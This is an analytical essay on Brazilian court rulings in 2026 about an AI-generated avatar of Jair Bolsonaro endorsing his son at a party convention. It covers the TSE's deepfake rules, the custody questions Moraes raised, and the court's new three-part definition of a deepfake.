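On 8 May 2026, the seven justices unanimously rejected the appeal. The TSE's *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026) holds that the ban has an "objective nature", so falsifying digital content for electoral purposes is enough for a breach, without proof that the video could mislead a voter. Cueva cited two 2025 decisions by individual TSE justices that reached the same conclusion. In one, Justice André Mendonça upheld a fine for an AI video in which Donald Trump appeared to support a local candidate.

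The ruling was bad news for anyone planning to use an avatar. A fake endorsement from a famous politician is close to what the PL showed at its convention, and Jair Bolsonaro supporting his own son is much more believable than Obama saying a few words for a mayor. An important difference is that the complaint in Fortaleza included the accusation that Leitão had not disclosed the use of AI, so the justices did not have to decide about a labelled video. Under their reasoning, though, a label would make little difference, because its purpose is to prevent people from being misled, and the court had held that it does not matter whether they could be.

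### Lindbergh Farias's football match

The next ruling, which went the other way, concerned an AI video that the PT federal deputy Lindbergh Farias posted on Instagram on 13 June 2026. It showed Lula, Farias and Flávio Bolsonaro in a football match between "Lula's team" and its political opponents. The caption claimed that Lula was thrashing the Bolsonaros on public security and linked the family to militias and organised crime. According to the PL's complaint, the video had about 30,600 views, and Farias had some 727,000 followers.

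The PL asked the TSE to remove the video and stop Farias from posting it again. It also wanted platforms to block copies automatically using a digital fingerprint, or hash. The party's main complaint was that the video carried no notice that it was synthetic, which, it said, brought the video close to a deepfake.

Mendonça granted part of the request. He considered satire, football metaphors and harsh criticism legitimate, and wanted the court to interfere as little as possible. But he was troubled that the figures looked like the real politicians and that he could find no clear notice that AI had been used. He reasoned that people often watch short clips on social media without context or much attention, so a playful tone does not rule out confusion. He gave Farias 24 hours to remove the post, but refused the automatic blocking because it could also block legitimate criticism and journalism.

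The order also barred Farias from reposting the video without clearly identifying the use of AI, so in practice he could post it again with a label. This is hard to reconcile with the Fortaleza ruling. The football video was synthetic, it showed living people, and Mendonça himself treated it as negative advertising against Flávio. On the strict reading of Article 9-C, it would have been unlawful even with a label.

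The full TSE unanimously upheld the order on 14 August in *Referendo na Medida Liminar na Representação nº 0601093-32.2026.6.00.0000* (2026). Six of the seven justices had also taken part in the Fortaleza decision, and the seventh, Toffoli, had replaced Cármen Lúcia. Mendonça cited no earlier rulings in his opinion, so he did not explain how the two decisions fit together. The order was also interim, based on a preliminary look at the case, and the missing label alone was enough to justify it. The justices had not formally abandoned the strict reading.

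Justice Floriano de Azevedo Marques voted for the order but wrote separately that Farias had broken both articles. He argued that synthetic content is false whenever it shows someone saying words they never said, even if it is meant to help a candidate, because voters should decide based on real statements. No other justice added an opinion on this point.

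## Did the avatar breach the terms of the house arrest?

A campaign video can comply with the election rules and still put a prisoner in breach of his custody conditions. Jair Bolsonaro lost a month of family visits because of a handwritten letter, which involved no AI.

Moraes asked Bolsonaro's lawyers to explain the avatar, and they denied that he had authorised it. Moraes does not appear to have announced a ruling. Bolsonaro stayed at home, and later reports on his custody mention no new condition or penalty because of the video.

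### The complaint and the order

The day after the convention, Lula's party, the PT, asked the STF to act. In its petition, PT (2026) quoted Moraes's 17 July ban on releasing "political-electoral manifestos" in any medium, "including by third parties". Moraes had cited the suspension of Bolsonaro's political rights as grounds for the ban.

The PT argued that the video met every part of this description. Bolsonaro's party had released it at a livestreamed national convention. The PT considered the speech political because it called Bolsonaro's imprisonment unjust, and electoral because it asked the audience to welcome Flávio as his replacement. It argued that the words "including by third parties" were meant to stop others from getting around the ban on his behalf, and that a synthetic voice was another medium. The PT considered the video worse than the letter because it reached a mass audience,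 used a banned form of advertising and came less than ten days after Moraes had penalised Bolsonaro.

The PT's petition reported what it called a flagrant breach and asked for copies to go to the prosecutor-general and the electoral prosecutors. It did not allege that Bolsonaro had written, recorded or approved the speech, nor did it ask Moraes to send him back to prison.

Moraes responded on the evening of Tuesday 28 July. He gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorised the use of his image and voice, and the prosecution also had an opportunity to comment, according to Souza. His order set out what could follow from either answer:

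- **If Bolsonaro had agreed,** this would be a "new and serious" breach only days after the last one, and Moraes could return him to the closed regime.
- **If he had not agreed,** Flávio and the PL had disrespected the court's order. The video might also be a deepfake under electoral law, because it linked a person's image and voice to a candidate without his express authorisation.

Some reports, including Estado de Minas' *STF questiona uso de 'deepfake' de Jair Bolsonaro em campanha presidencial* (2026), mentioned only the electoral half of the second point. The other half is more far-reaching because it assumes that an order made in Bolsonaro's sentence proceedings also binds his son and his party.

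Moraes's description of a deepfake also differs from Article 9-C of the TSE's rules, under which Bolsonaro's consent would not have helped Flávio. Moraes cited the TSE's Fortaleza ruling in the same order, according to Mac Cord and Souza's *Vídeo de IA: Moraes quer explicação* (2026), but that ruling's reasoning does not depend on consent either. On the text of the rules, then, Bolsonaro confirming that he had consented could have got both father and son into trouble, rather than just one of them.

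### The lawyers' reply

The lawyers answered on 29 July, well before the deadline, as Jornal de Brasília's *'Bolsonaro não autorizou a utilização de sua imagem e voz'* (2026) reported. They said that Bolsonaro had not authorised the video and could not have done so, given his isolation. Flávio had been unable to visit since 13 July, and other family visits had stopped on 17 July. According to Souza and Iago Mac Cord, the lawyers argued that these restrictions showed there had been no contact aimed at obtaining "specific authorisation".

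This makes an agreement in the last week before the convention less likely, but it does not rule out an earlier one. PL leaders had been discussing AI endorsements since November 2025. Until 13 July, Flávio had free access to the house as one of his father's lawyers, as Freitas and Abrão (2026) note in *PGR é contra recursos e recomenda manter Bolsonaro sem visitas*. Other lawyers could still enter after 17 July, and Michelle Bolsonaro, who was looking after her husband at home, sent her own video to the convention. None of this is evidence that anyone asked him about the avatar, but his isolation was not complete enough to prove the denial.

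Although Moraes had not asked about it, the lawyers added that Bolsonaro's sons had used his public image in party politics "notoriously and continuously" since his presidency, and that he had never objected. They attributed this to the natural trust between a father and his sons.

That addition helped Flávio by presenting the video as part of a long-standing family practice, but it was less useful to Jair. If he had always let his sons use his image, he may have given them tacit permission to continue, and a stricter judge could have asked whether that was enough for a breach. The phrase "specific authorisation" left this possibility open.

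*Os argumentos de um ex-ministro do TSE que não vê ilegalidade* (Amorim, 2026) says the denial moved the pressure to Flávio's campaign. This is politically plausible, since the campaign now had to defend a video that Jair Bolsonaro had not approved, but its legal position under Article 9-C had not changed.

### What happened to his custody

Moraes and the prosecutor-general, Paulo Gonet, returned to the terms of Bolsonaro's custody several times after the lawyers' reply:

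- By 8 August, Moraes had refused a request for Bolsonaro to see his sons on Father's Day. Terra's *Moraes nega pedido de Bolsonaro para receber os filhos* (2026) attributed the ban on visits to the letter.
- On 12 August, Gonet advised Moraes to reject Bolsonaro's appeals against the July restrictions.
- On 21 August, when Moraes let Carlos and Jair Renan Bolsonaro visit again, he kept the bans on political visits and political statements, and repeated that a breach could mean a return to the closed regime, Sputnik Brasil reported.
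- On 6 October, two days after the first round, Gonet supported the return of Flávio's visits. He saw no reason to maintain the suspension, which was due to end on 13 October, according to Girotto (2026), in *PGR defende volta de visitas de Flávio a Bolsonaro*.

Gonet came closest to addressing the subject in public in his August opinion. He argued that Bolsonaro, although serving his sentence at home, was still under the restrictions of the closed regime, including an absolute ban on using social media, directly or indirectly. Bolsonaro was also not allowed to communicate with the outside world or record videos. Gonet thought that the right to receive visits was not absolute, and that Bolsonaro's right to a defence was safe because his other lawyers could still see him. Freitas and Abrão describe the opinion as being about the letter and the visits, and do not mention the avatar. A ban on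 recording videos would not obviously have covered the avatar anyway, because an avatar can be made without a new recording of the person.

The decision of 21 August is the best indication of how Moraes regarded the avatar. The 30-day suspension of family visits had just run out, so he had an opportunity to extend it. Instead he readmitted two of the sons, including Carlos, who had spoken by video at the same convention. He probably would not have done that if he had just found a "new and serious" breach. He may have accepted the denial, decided that he could not disprove it, or preferred to wait for the TSE. Any of these would explain why the restrictions did not change, but none amounts to a finding that the video was compatible with the house arrest.

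### If Bolsonaro had authorised the video

The legal question is easier if Bolsonaro approved the avatar. A politician who approves a speechwriter's draft makes the words his own, and it should not matter whether he then reads them aloud or has software do it. The July ban applied to any medium and to statements released through other people, so an approved avatar would have reached a larger audience than the letter but been the same kind of breach.

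José Jance Marques, the lawyer and researcher whom Souza interviewed, did not think the election rules prohibited people from making avatars of themselves. But Bolsonaro had lost his political rights and was not allowed to use a telephone or computer, so Marques thought Bolsonaro would subvert both the TSE's prohibitions and the terms of his sentence by using a clone to take part indirectly in his son's launch.

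Bolsonaro's involvement would be difficult to prove. Moraes asked Bolsonaro himself, who was almost certain to deny it, whether or not the denial was true, because admitting it could have sent him back to prison. His answer did put his position on record, which would have made any later evidence of his involvement more damaging.

There were other places to look, but each has limits:

- **Platform records.** A commercial cloning service's identity check would show, at most, that Bolsonaro had agreed to a clone, not that he approved this speech.
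- **Visitor logs.** These can show that someone from the campaign had an opportunity to ask him, but they do not contain the conversation.
- **Messages and drafts.** A script with his corrections, or a message reporting his approval, would be much stronger evidence. Investigators would need access to the campaign's files or devices to find one.
- **Witnesses.** The people who commissioned the video would know whether he had approved it, but they were his son's allies.

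Moraes had not faced this problem with the letter. Bolsonaro's lawyers made a similar argument then, telling the court that he had not known the letter would be made public (Panho, 2026, *Moraes vai ouvir Gonet sobre carta de Jair Bolsonaro lida em live*). But he had written it, and Gonet could infer its purpose from the text. The avatar's speech was just as public in tone, but that is evidence of the scriptwriter's intentions, not Bolsonaro's.

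Moraes's two scenarios also left little room for a general permission. The July letter had named Flávio as his father's spokesman. If Bolsonaro had also told his son, before the visits stopped, to use his image however he liked, Bolsonaro would have agreed to the use of his likeness without knowing the script. The resulting speech would be hard to call his own statement. Punishing him for not objecting would also be harsh, since he could hardly object in public without making another political statement. He could still object through his lawyers in court, but they did not criticise the video when they had the chance.

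### If he had not authorised it

The words were the party's, and it is harder to say whether the July ban applied to it. The phrase "including by third parties" could mean only that Bolsonaro may not use other people to release his statements, or it could mean that nobody may release a political statement in his name, even without his involvement.

The narrow reading fits the setting better. Moraes issued the order in proceedings about Jair Bolsonaro's sentence and based it on Bolsonaro's loss of political rights. Flávio and the PL still had theirs, so they were free to campaign and to remind voters whom Bolsonaro supported. Admar Gonzaga, a former TSE justice, told Amorim that he saw nothing illegal in the video, partly because it repeated a position the public already knew. Gonzaga is not a neutral observer, because he has worked as a lawyer for the Bolsonaro family. He also claimed that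 the convention was a private meeting for party members, but it was livestreamed.

The broad reading would also be hard to limit, since it could apply to a supporter who reposts an old clip of Bolsonaro praising his son, or to a candidate who quotes the July letter in a debate. Critics had already raised this kind of objection in July 2025, when earlier restrictions made it unclear what Bolsonaro could safely say. One of them told Correio Braziliense (2025) that the uncertainty had a chilling effect, in which people stay silent because they cannot tell what might get them into trouble, even though no judge openly censors them.

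The PT relied on a good argument for the other side. If only the prisoner's own messages count, a party can get around the ban by making sure he knows nothing. It can write the endorsement it wants, play it in his voice and truthfully tell the judge he was not involved. Voters would hear almost exactly what they would have heard if he had been free to speak, so a ban meant to keep him out of the campaign would have very little effect.

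But even if that is a loophole, custody conditions are a poor way to close it, because a judge enforces them by penalizing the prisoner. If Jair Bolsonaro did not know about the video, sending him back to prison would severely punish a sick man for what his son's campaign did. Moraes had already used the obvious measure against Flávio, the ban on visits. He could have ordered the PL to take the video down, but accounts of his order mention no such demand. The rules that the TSE enforces suit the problem better because they apply directly to parties and candidates.

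Flávio could not easily have blamed others in the party either, because his campaign's lawyers had assessed the legal risks in advance. According to the PT's petition, the host introduced the video to him as one of three surprises, but the surprise was probably for the audience's benefit.

### The avatar and the letter

The PT treated the two episodes as nearly identical. They look less alike once the question is who chose the words:

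| What the public received | Who chose the words? | Whose voice? | Would it be Bolsonaro's own statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letter that Flávio read out | Jair Bolsonaro | Flávio's | Yes, and Moraes found a breach |
| An avatar with an approved script | A scriptwriter, with his approval | An imitation of Jair's | Probably |
| An avatar made without his knowledge | The party | An imitation of Jair's | No |
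| An old recording, shown again | Jair Bolsonaro, before the ban | Jair's | Not a new one |

Bolsonaro contributes nothing to an unauthorised avatar, so it is less his own communication than the letter was, even though it feels more direct to viewers, who see his face and hear what sounds like his voice. The custody conditions covered what he communicated, so authorship should matter more than resemblance in deciding whether he breached them. How convincing the imitation was and how it might affect voters are questions for electoral law.

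An ally who reads out a letter gives the audience a reason to believe that Bolsonaro wrote it. The avatar, by contrast, said in its first sentences that it was not Bolsonaro. That disclosure supports the defence's account only slightly, because a campaign would have included it whether or not the account was true, as the election rules required a label.

### Which court should decide?

On 30 July, Jornal de Brasília's *Ministros do TSE veem interferência de Moraes em cobrança sobre IA* (2026) reported that three justices of the electoral court (TSE) had objected almost immediately to Moraes's order, which they saw as interference. They considered the video part of the October election and therefore a matter for the TSE. Two weeks later, the same newspaper's *Avatar de Bolsonaro causa atrito entre TSE e STF* (2026) reported that justices were warning that Moraes's involvement could harm the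 fight against fake news before the election. If the two courts defined deepfakes differently, campaigns and platforms would find it harder to know what to remove.

Nunes Marques, the TSE's president, was also in charge of the case against Flávio there. He told the press that the use of AI could not be criminalised and that the technology was part of everyday life. Souza presented this as the opposite of Moraes's position and as a sign of how the TSE would handle the case. The remark was unwise while the case was pending before him, particularly as Bolsonaro had appointed him to the STF. But it did not really contradict Moraes, who was concerned with one speech in a prisoner's voice and had not claimed that AI in campaigns was illegal as such.

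Each court had good grounds to rule on part of the dispute. Moraes supervised the sentence, so he was entitled to ask whether Bolsonaro had broken its conditions, which the TSE could not have decided. The TSE had the power to decide whether the video was unlawful advertising and whether to penalise the campaign.

The overlap came from the second half of Moraes's order, where he considered how electoral law might classify the video. When dealing with the letter two weeks earlier, he had left such questions to the electoral authorities. This time he described the possible electoral offence himself and made it depend on consent, although the TSE's rule does not. He had presided over the TSE when it adopted the deepfake ban in 2024, but he no longer sat on that court. His wording was conditional and did not bind the TSE, so "interference" is a strong word for it. The complaint still had some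 substance, because the STF's best-known justice had publicly suggested an answer before the TSE's judges had voted.

The justices could have avoided most of this friction by treating two questions separately. Moraes needed to know whether Bolsonaro had taken part, which he could determine without defining a deepfake. That definition was for the TSE to decide, and under its own rule it did not depend on whether Bolsonaro had consented.

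## Why did the electoral court not punish the campaign?

On 1 September 2026, the TSE voted four to three not to fine Flávio Bolsonaro for his father's avatar or order the video's removal. The majority saw the speech as a message of support to party members, not as electoral advertising. It also held that the deepfake ban covers only electoral advertising, so the ban did not apply. In the same judgment, the court wrote a new definition of a deepfake for the rest of the campaign.

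### The petition and the defence

The Brasil da Esperança federation, made up of the PT, the Communist Party of Brazil (PCdoB) and the Green Party (PV), filed the petition on 26 July, the same day that the PT complained to the STF. The federation accused Flávio of early electoral advertising and irregular use of AI, according to Grecchi (2026) in *Eleições 2026*. TVT News' *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio Bolsonaro* (2026) reported that it also wanted the video taken offline.

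The two accusations depended on different rules. One relied on the rule that, before 16 August, Brazilian politicians may announce their plans and praise each other but may not explicitly ask the public for votes. The AI accusation concerned the form of the message and relied on the deepfake ban in Article 9-C.

Each accusation could also support the other. If the video was advertising, the deepfake ban clearly applied to it. A deepfake could in turn count as early advertising even without a request for votes, because Article 3-A of Resolution 23.610 extends that category to electoral content spread by a means or in a form prohibited during the official campaign period.

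Flávio could not claim that his father had agreed to the video, because his father's lawyers had already denied it. He argued instead in an August brief that a campaign may use AI to depict someone without that person's approval, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Flávio Bolsonaro defende ao TSE uso de IA sem aval* (2026).

The argument that the campaign did not need Jair Bolsonaro's consent is sound, but it could not make a deepfake lawful, because the ban in Article 9-C applies with or without consent. The labelling rules do not mention consent, and a general consent requirement would let politicians veto satire about themselves. Brazil's constitution protects a person's image, but it was up to Bolsonaro to assert that right, and his lawyers had not complained. The argument was more useful as an answer to Moraes, who had treated consent as relevant.

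The defence also argued that a speech at a party convention is not early electoral advertising, and the majority agreed. Its other argument was that the party had warned the delegates they were watching AI. The majority could rule for Flávio without relying on that warning, because a message that is not advertising falls outside the ban even without a label.

### Five weeks without a consensus

The TSE's rules did not say how to treat an AI video at a party convention, as Correio Braziliense (2026) noted on 30 July. Nunes Marques was the rapporteur, the justice who prepares a case and votes first. He wanted the court to look for common ground before judging the case.

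By 11 August, the court was planning a closed meeting on how to judge synthetic content in the 2026 campaigns, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE busca consenso sobre uso de IA e deepfake nas eleições* (2026). Grecchi reported that Nunes Marques had called the meeting for 13 August and that the court would judge the avatar case only afterwards.

The court still had no consensus on 25 August, when Mendonça proposed a narrower definition of deepfake (Borges, 2026, *André Mendonça propõe amenizar entendimento de deepfake*). He proposed it as a *tese*, a general rule that a court adopts along with its decision so that other judges can apply it. He made the proposal in a decision that still ordered the removal of an AI video with images of Flávio, according to O Dia's *Mendonça propõe tese para julgamento sobre deep fake no TSE* (2026).

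By 1 September, the official campaign had been running for more than two weeks, and the first round was 33 days away. The judgment could affect more than 50 other cases, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). Some involved videos that simulated political support, and others involved nonexistent opinion polls. This backlog helps explain why the justices wrote a general definition, although they could have decided the avatar case without one.

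### Why the speech was not advertising

Nunes Marques's argument had five steps:

1. The convention was a closed event, even though the party streamed it on YouTube.
2. The avatar addressed party members, and a statement of support to them is not necessarily advertising to the electorate.
3. The speech did not ask for votes. The last line mentioned the office that Flávio was seeking, but it did not call on citizens to do anything.
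4. Streaming a convention does not automatically turn what people say there into advertising.
5. The ban on deepfakes applies only to electoral advertising, so it did not cover this video.

The first two steps come from Abrão's *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro* (2026), and the third from Bahia Notícias' *TSE forma maioria para livrar Flávio Bolsonaro de punição por avatar*. Mendonça, Toffoli and Antonio Carlos Ferreira voted with Nunes Marques. Jair Bolsonaro appointed Nunes Marques and Mendonça to the STF, but Lula appointed Toffoli, so the result does not simply reflect who chose the judges.

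Terra's *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito* (2026) gives a shorter explanation, which is that the party used the video only at the convention, before the official campaign began. The timing cannot be enough on its own, because the offence of early advertising always takes place before the official campaign. The argument must therefore rest on the audience and the lack of a request for votes.

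Both points are open to challenge. Under a rule the TSE added in 2024, an explicit request for votes does not need the words "vote for", because a judge can infer it from expressions with the same meaning. The avatar asked its audience to welcome "with open arms" the man Jair Bolsonaro had chosen to replace him. Delegates could do that by nominating Flávio and working for his campaign, but a viewer at home who did not belong to the party could do little except vote for him. Nunes Marques's reading is reasonable for the people in the hall, but less convincing for those watching on YouTube.

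His view of the audience has some support in Brazilian election law. The law separates three kinds of political advertising, according to the *Guia das Eleições 2026* from Bahia's regional electoral court (TRE-BA). Party advertising promotes a party and its programme, intra-party advertising seeks the support of the members who choose candidates, and electoral advertising seeks the public's votes.

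The court had recently considered which rules should apply to intra-party advertising online. A contributor to the TSE's public consultation on the 2026 rules pointed out that the court had always regarded such advertising as a message to convention delegates, and warned that applying all the normal internet rules would let ordinary voters start campaigning early. The court partly agreed. The TSE adopted the final text in March, applying Articles 57-C to 57-J of Law 9.504 to online intra-party advertising where applicable. It dropped Articles 57-A and 57-B, which had been in the draft and which set the start date for online campaigning and list who may do it.

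This history supports the majority because the court already expected party messages to appear online and did not treat all of them as electoral advertising. But the court did not exempt them from every rule, and the articles that remained include 57-D, which courts use to fine campaigns for unlawful AI content. The avatar is also an unusual example of intra-party advertising, since it did not ask the delegates to choose Flávio over a rival.

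The fifth step is the hardest to defend from the text of the rules. Article 3-C, which extends the AI provisions beyond the official campaign, refers to political content without requiring it to be electoral advertising. The majority's limit can still be compatible with the article, because the phrase "as far as they are applicable" leaves room for exceptions and the ban would still cover early advertising. But on this reading, the ban does not cover a realistic, unlabelled deepfake that a party shows only to its own members, however misleading it is.

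Nunes Marques also said that using AI at a convention did not, by itself, show an intention to get around electoral law. Article 9-C does not require that intention. The test is whether the content was meant to help or harm a candidacy, and an endorsement of Flávio clearly was. The remark makes more sense as a point about fairness. He said the court was only now beginning to define the limits of the rule, so a party could hardly have known them in July. But the PL had some warning, because in May the TSE had unanimously applied the ban to fake endorsements in the Fortaleza case, without asking whether anyone might believe them.

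### The three tests

AP (2026) quotes the opening of the new definition as "synthetic content produced or manipulated via artificial intelligence or equivalent technology". Terra divides the whole definition into three tests, and content must meet all of them:

- **Synthetic content:** someone has generated or manipulated the material with AI or an equivalent technology.
- **Realism:** the result is realistic enough to confuse a voter.
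- **A person's likeness:** the material creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person.

Article 9-C already included synthetic content and a person's likeness as conditions, but realism is new, at least as an express condition. Five justices supported adding it, and four of them had taken part in the Fortaleza ruling less than four months earlier. Under the new definition, a crude video of Barack Obama supporting a mayoral candidate would probably not be a deepfake. The campaign could still face a fine for leaving out the label.

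Reports differ on what the five-to-two vote covered. AP links it to the definition of a deepfake, while Meio News and TVT News link it to the rule that the ban applies only to electoral advertising. The difference probably matters little, because Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques opposed the limit to electoral advertising and, according to Terra, also rejected the new approach to defining a deepfake. In a separate vote on streaming, the court held by four to three that broadcasting a convention online does not automatically turn a statement of support into early advertising. Judges have to consider the content, language, intended audience and context.

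Nunes Marques gave examples of what is not a deepfake. Stylised avatars, drawings and caricatures are excluded if they do not look real. So are adjustments to picture or sound quality, logos, short musical or visual idents and other graphic elements of a campaign's identity. Most of the items in this second group were already exempt from labelling. The exclusion of stylised images is more important because it allows a campaign to use a talking cartoon of a politician, which a literal reading of Article 9-C would have banned.

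Mixed cases will be harder, such as a campaign video that combines a cartoon face with a cloned voice that sounds exactly like the real person. The definition covers a person's image or voice, so a convincing voice might be enough to meet it. But a judge could look at the video as a whole and decide that nobody would mistake a cartoon for a recording.

The definition applies to similar cases already before the electoral courts, according to Aqui Acontece's *TSE rejeita ação para derrubar imagem de Bolsonaro feita por inteligência artificial*. It should help campaigns that posted obvious jokes but do little for those that posted lifelike endorsements. An invented opinion poll would not be a deepfake unless a synthetic person presented the numbers, although other rules against false information could still apply.

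It also covers a large amount of new advertising. AP reported that broadcasters had to set aside 14 minutes a day before the first round, which would add up to nearly 1,000 thirty-second advertisements. Presidential candidates also had separate 12.5-minute blocks.

### The dissents

Villas Bôas Cueva, Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha voted against Flávio. According to Terra, all three argued that even if the video was lawful as part of a convention, it became unlawful when the party streamed it on social networks. TVT News reported that they also thought the court should take the AI manipulation into account whether or not the speech explicitly asked for votes.

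The argument about streaming is strong. The PL and Flávio chose to stream the convention on their public YouTube channels. If a party can make a message internal by calling the event closed, it can address the whole country before 16 August and still say that it was speaking to its members. The PL also labelled the video as the rules require for electoral advertising. This suggests that the party thought the advertising rules might apply, though it may just have been cautious.

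Since 2024, the TSE has expressly allowed parties to stream pre-campaign events on their own channels. Parties could hardly use that permission if every streamed speech counted as advertising. Conventions are also newsworthy, and it would be odd to penalise a party for letting the public see how it chooses a presidential candidate. But permission to stream an event does not have to cover everything shown there. The court could have let the party broadcast the live speeches and still treated a pre-produced video with a synthetic endorsement as advertising. That distinction would have followed from the factors the majority told judges to consider.

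Cueva and Azevedo Marques disagreed with more of the judgment. Cueva considered synthetic content made to help or harm a candidacy enough, regardless of how realistic it looked. This was consistent with the Fortaleza ruling, which he wrote. Azevedo Marques thought the resolution already banned deepfakes broadly, which fits his separate opinion on Lindbergh Farias's football video.

Their approach is easy to apply because a judge does not have to guess what an average voter would believe. It would also have avoided changing the definition two weeks after the campaign officially started. But it would ban harmless material, including a clearly labelled cartoon that speaks in a politician's voice.

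Aranha's disagreement with the majority was narrower, over whether the streamed video was advertising. Unlike two other justices, she did not oppose limiting the ban to electoral advertising, and she appears to have accepted the realism test. If one of the four majority justices had shared her view of the video, Flávio would have lost.

### The same 46 seconds in three settings

Each row shows the judgment's effect on the same video in a different place, with the avatar, script and label unchanged.

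| Setting | Does it meet the three tests? | Is it electoral advertising? | Result under the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the screen in the hall, 25 July | Probably | No | No penalty |
| Streamed live on YouTube, 25 July | Probably | No, by four votes to three | No penalty |
| Broadcast as a campaign advertisement in September | Probably | Yes | Probably a banned deepfake |

The avatar clearly meets two of the tests. Its content is synthetic, as it said in its first sentence, and it creates the image and voice of a living person. Whether it meets the realism test is less certain. It was a lifelike imitation, not a drawing or caricature, but the label might have made it unable to confuse a voter.

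When shown in the hall, the video is not advertising, so it does not break the ban. Even the dissenters were willing to assume that it might be lawful there. The audience had come to a party meeting, and the avatar asked them to support the party's choice.

The livestream showed the same file to a different audience. The majority said that a broadcast does not automatically change the nature of the message. The word "automatically" leaves room for a different result at another convention. If an avatar addressed viewers at home and asked them to vote for Flávio in October, that would probably be early advertising, even if the party called the event closed.

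If the video ran as an advertisement in September, it would address the whole electorate during the official campaign. The lack of a direct request for votes would no longer help the campaign, because campaign material can then count as electoral advertising without one. At 46 seconds, the video would be too long for a thirty-second slot but could run in the longer blocks for presidential candidates. If a court found that it met the realism test, the campaign could face the penalties for a banned deepfake.

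A short clip cut from the livestream is harder to classify, because the majority's rule covers the transmission of a convention and the clip would appear without the rest of the event. If Flávio's campaign had posted the clip to the public after 16 August, it would almost certainly have been electoral advertising. If the campaign had posted it on 26 July, a judge would have had to consider the caption, the account and the intended audience.

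These results depend much more on the date and the audience than on the risk of deception. Someone who mistook the avatar for a real recording in July would have been just as wrong as someone who did so in September. The usual justification is that electoral courts regulate advertising and should leave other political speech alone, particularly before a campaign begins. This is a reasonable limit on their power, but it does not protect viewers who see a convincing imitation before 16 August.

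### Can a labelled video confuse a voter?

Terra reports that content must be able to confuse the voter to meet the realism test, while Meio News reports that it must be realistic enough to simulate a real recording. The two versions will usually lead to the same result for an unlabelled video, but may not for a labelled one.

The September advertisement is a deepfake if the test is whether a video looks and sounds like a real recording, because a label does not make the PL's avatar any less lifelike. If the test is whether a voter could be confused, the whole video matters, including the notice at the beginning. A campaign could then argue that nobody who heard an avatar say "What you are seeing here is not me" would take it for the real Bolsonaro.

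That argument covers only confusion about whether a recording is genuine, but voters can also be confused about whether the person shown approved the words. The avatar called itself a simulation of Bolsonaro's image and voice, but it did not say who had written the speech. A viewer could understand the notice and still assume that Bolsonaro had agreed to the message, although his lawyers said he had not.

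Third, viewers could be mistaken about the person's opinions. The avatar was unlikely to mislead anyone about whom Bolsonaro supported, because he had already endorsed his son in the July letter. The risk would be much greater with an avatar of a politician who had stayed neutral or backed someone else. Labeling that video as artificial would not correct the false impression that the politician supported the candidate.

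Before the judgment, the election lawyer Luís Antônio da Silva Filho took the broader view in an interview for Correio Braziliense's *TSE contra a desinformação* (2026). He said that the electoral courts prohibit content that can mislead voters, especially artificial statements attributed to public figures. He saw signs of a possible violation if the party had used the technology to simulate a statement Bolsonaro did not make. The interview mentions the avatar's opening notice, but he did not treat it as a defence.

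The TSE's order on the football video supports the opposite conclusion, because it let Farias repost the video with a label. But that video showed an invented football match, which most viewers could recognise as a joke once they saw the label. The Bolsonaro avatar looks into the camera and endorses his son, as Bolsonaro would in a real campaign video. The order also came before the new definition.

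If a label were a complete defence, the ban would apply mainly to realistic content with a missing or inadequate label, which the labelling rules already prohibit. The ban would still allow heavier penalties for the worst cases, but it would no longer be a separate limit on what campaigns may do. This is a good reason to apply the realism test to the likeness itself, regardless of any label, although the words "able to confuse the voter" better fit a test that takes the label into account.

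The justices did not have to choose between the two readings on 1 September, because they had already decided that the avatar was not advertising. Their votes still give some idea of how they might have treated the video as a September advertisement. Cueva and Azevedo Marques would have banned it with or without a label. Aranha voted against the streamed version even though it was labelled, so she probably did not consider the label sufficient. A campaign that broadcast the avatar in September could therefore have expected three votes against it, and a fourth would have defeated it.

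## Was the avatar used again, and did it affect the election?

After the September ruling, Flávio Bolsonaro had good reason to keep his father's avatar out of his advertisements, because a court could have treated it as a banned deepfake and cancelled his candidacy. A video with Jair Bolsonaro's voice had appeared at another PL convention in August, but it is unclear whether the voice was AI-generated. Flávio won the first round but lost the runoff. It is impossible to tell from the polls whether the avatar helped him, hurt him or made no difference.

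### The voice in Santa Catarina

On 1 August, a week after the São Paulo event, the PL held its state convention in Santa Catarina, where it nominated Carlos Bolsonaro for the Senate. The party played a video with Jair Bolsonaro's voice and images of him, including photographs of him with his sons, with his hands joined in prayer, and hugging Flávio, according to *Lula e Flávio contrariam regra eleitoral e pedem votos* (Bernardes and Holanda, 2026). The voice told the audience that "my dream is your dream". The reporters could not tell whether the voice was a recording or a clone, and the campaign did not reply before the newspaper went to press.

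The voice said that in the hardest moment of his life, he had asked God only not to leave his seven-year-old daughter an orphan. Bolsonaro's daughter was seven when a man stabbed him at a campaign event in September 2018, so he probably first said this around that time. Bernardes and Holanda also noted that the voice repeated statements Bolsonaro had made before. The simplest explanation is therefore an archive recording, although cloning software can read out old sentences as easily as new ones.

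An unaltered recording is not synthetic, so it needs no AI label and cannot be a deepfake. The audience would have heard much the same thing from a cloned voice reading the same sentences, but the clone would have needed a label, and the PL would again have had to argue that a convention speech is not electoral advertising.

Flávio's speech at the event was legally riskier than the avatar's script. He told people to vote for him even if they did not like him, two weeks before candidates could lawfully ask for votes. Lula also asked for votes that day, at a PT convention in Bahia.

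### What the campaign used instead

In August, Flávio said he would use his father's image in the campaign in accordance with the law, according to Correio do Povo's *Flávio diz que usará imagem do pai na campanha conforme a lei*. He could still legally show old footage, photographs and cardboard figures, and after 1 September he could also use drawings and caricatures that nobody would mistake for a recording.

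At its main rallies, the campaign relied on people who could attend in person. Flávio opened his campaign on Copacabana beach on 16 August with his running mate and other PL candidates. He lamented his father's absence and called him an "honest, incorruptible man", according to Brasil de Fato's *Flávio Bolsonaro lamenta ausência do pai em lançamento de campanha* (2026).

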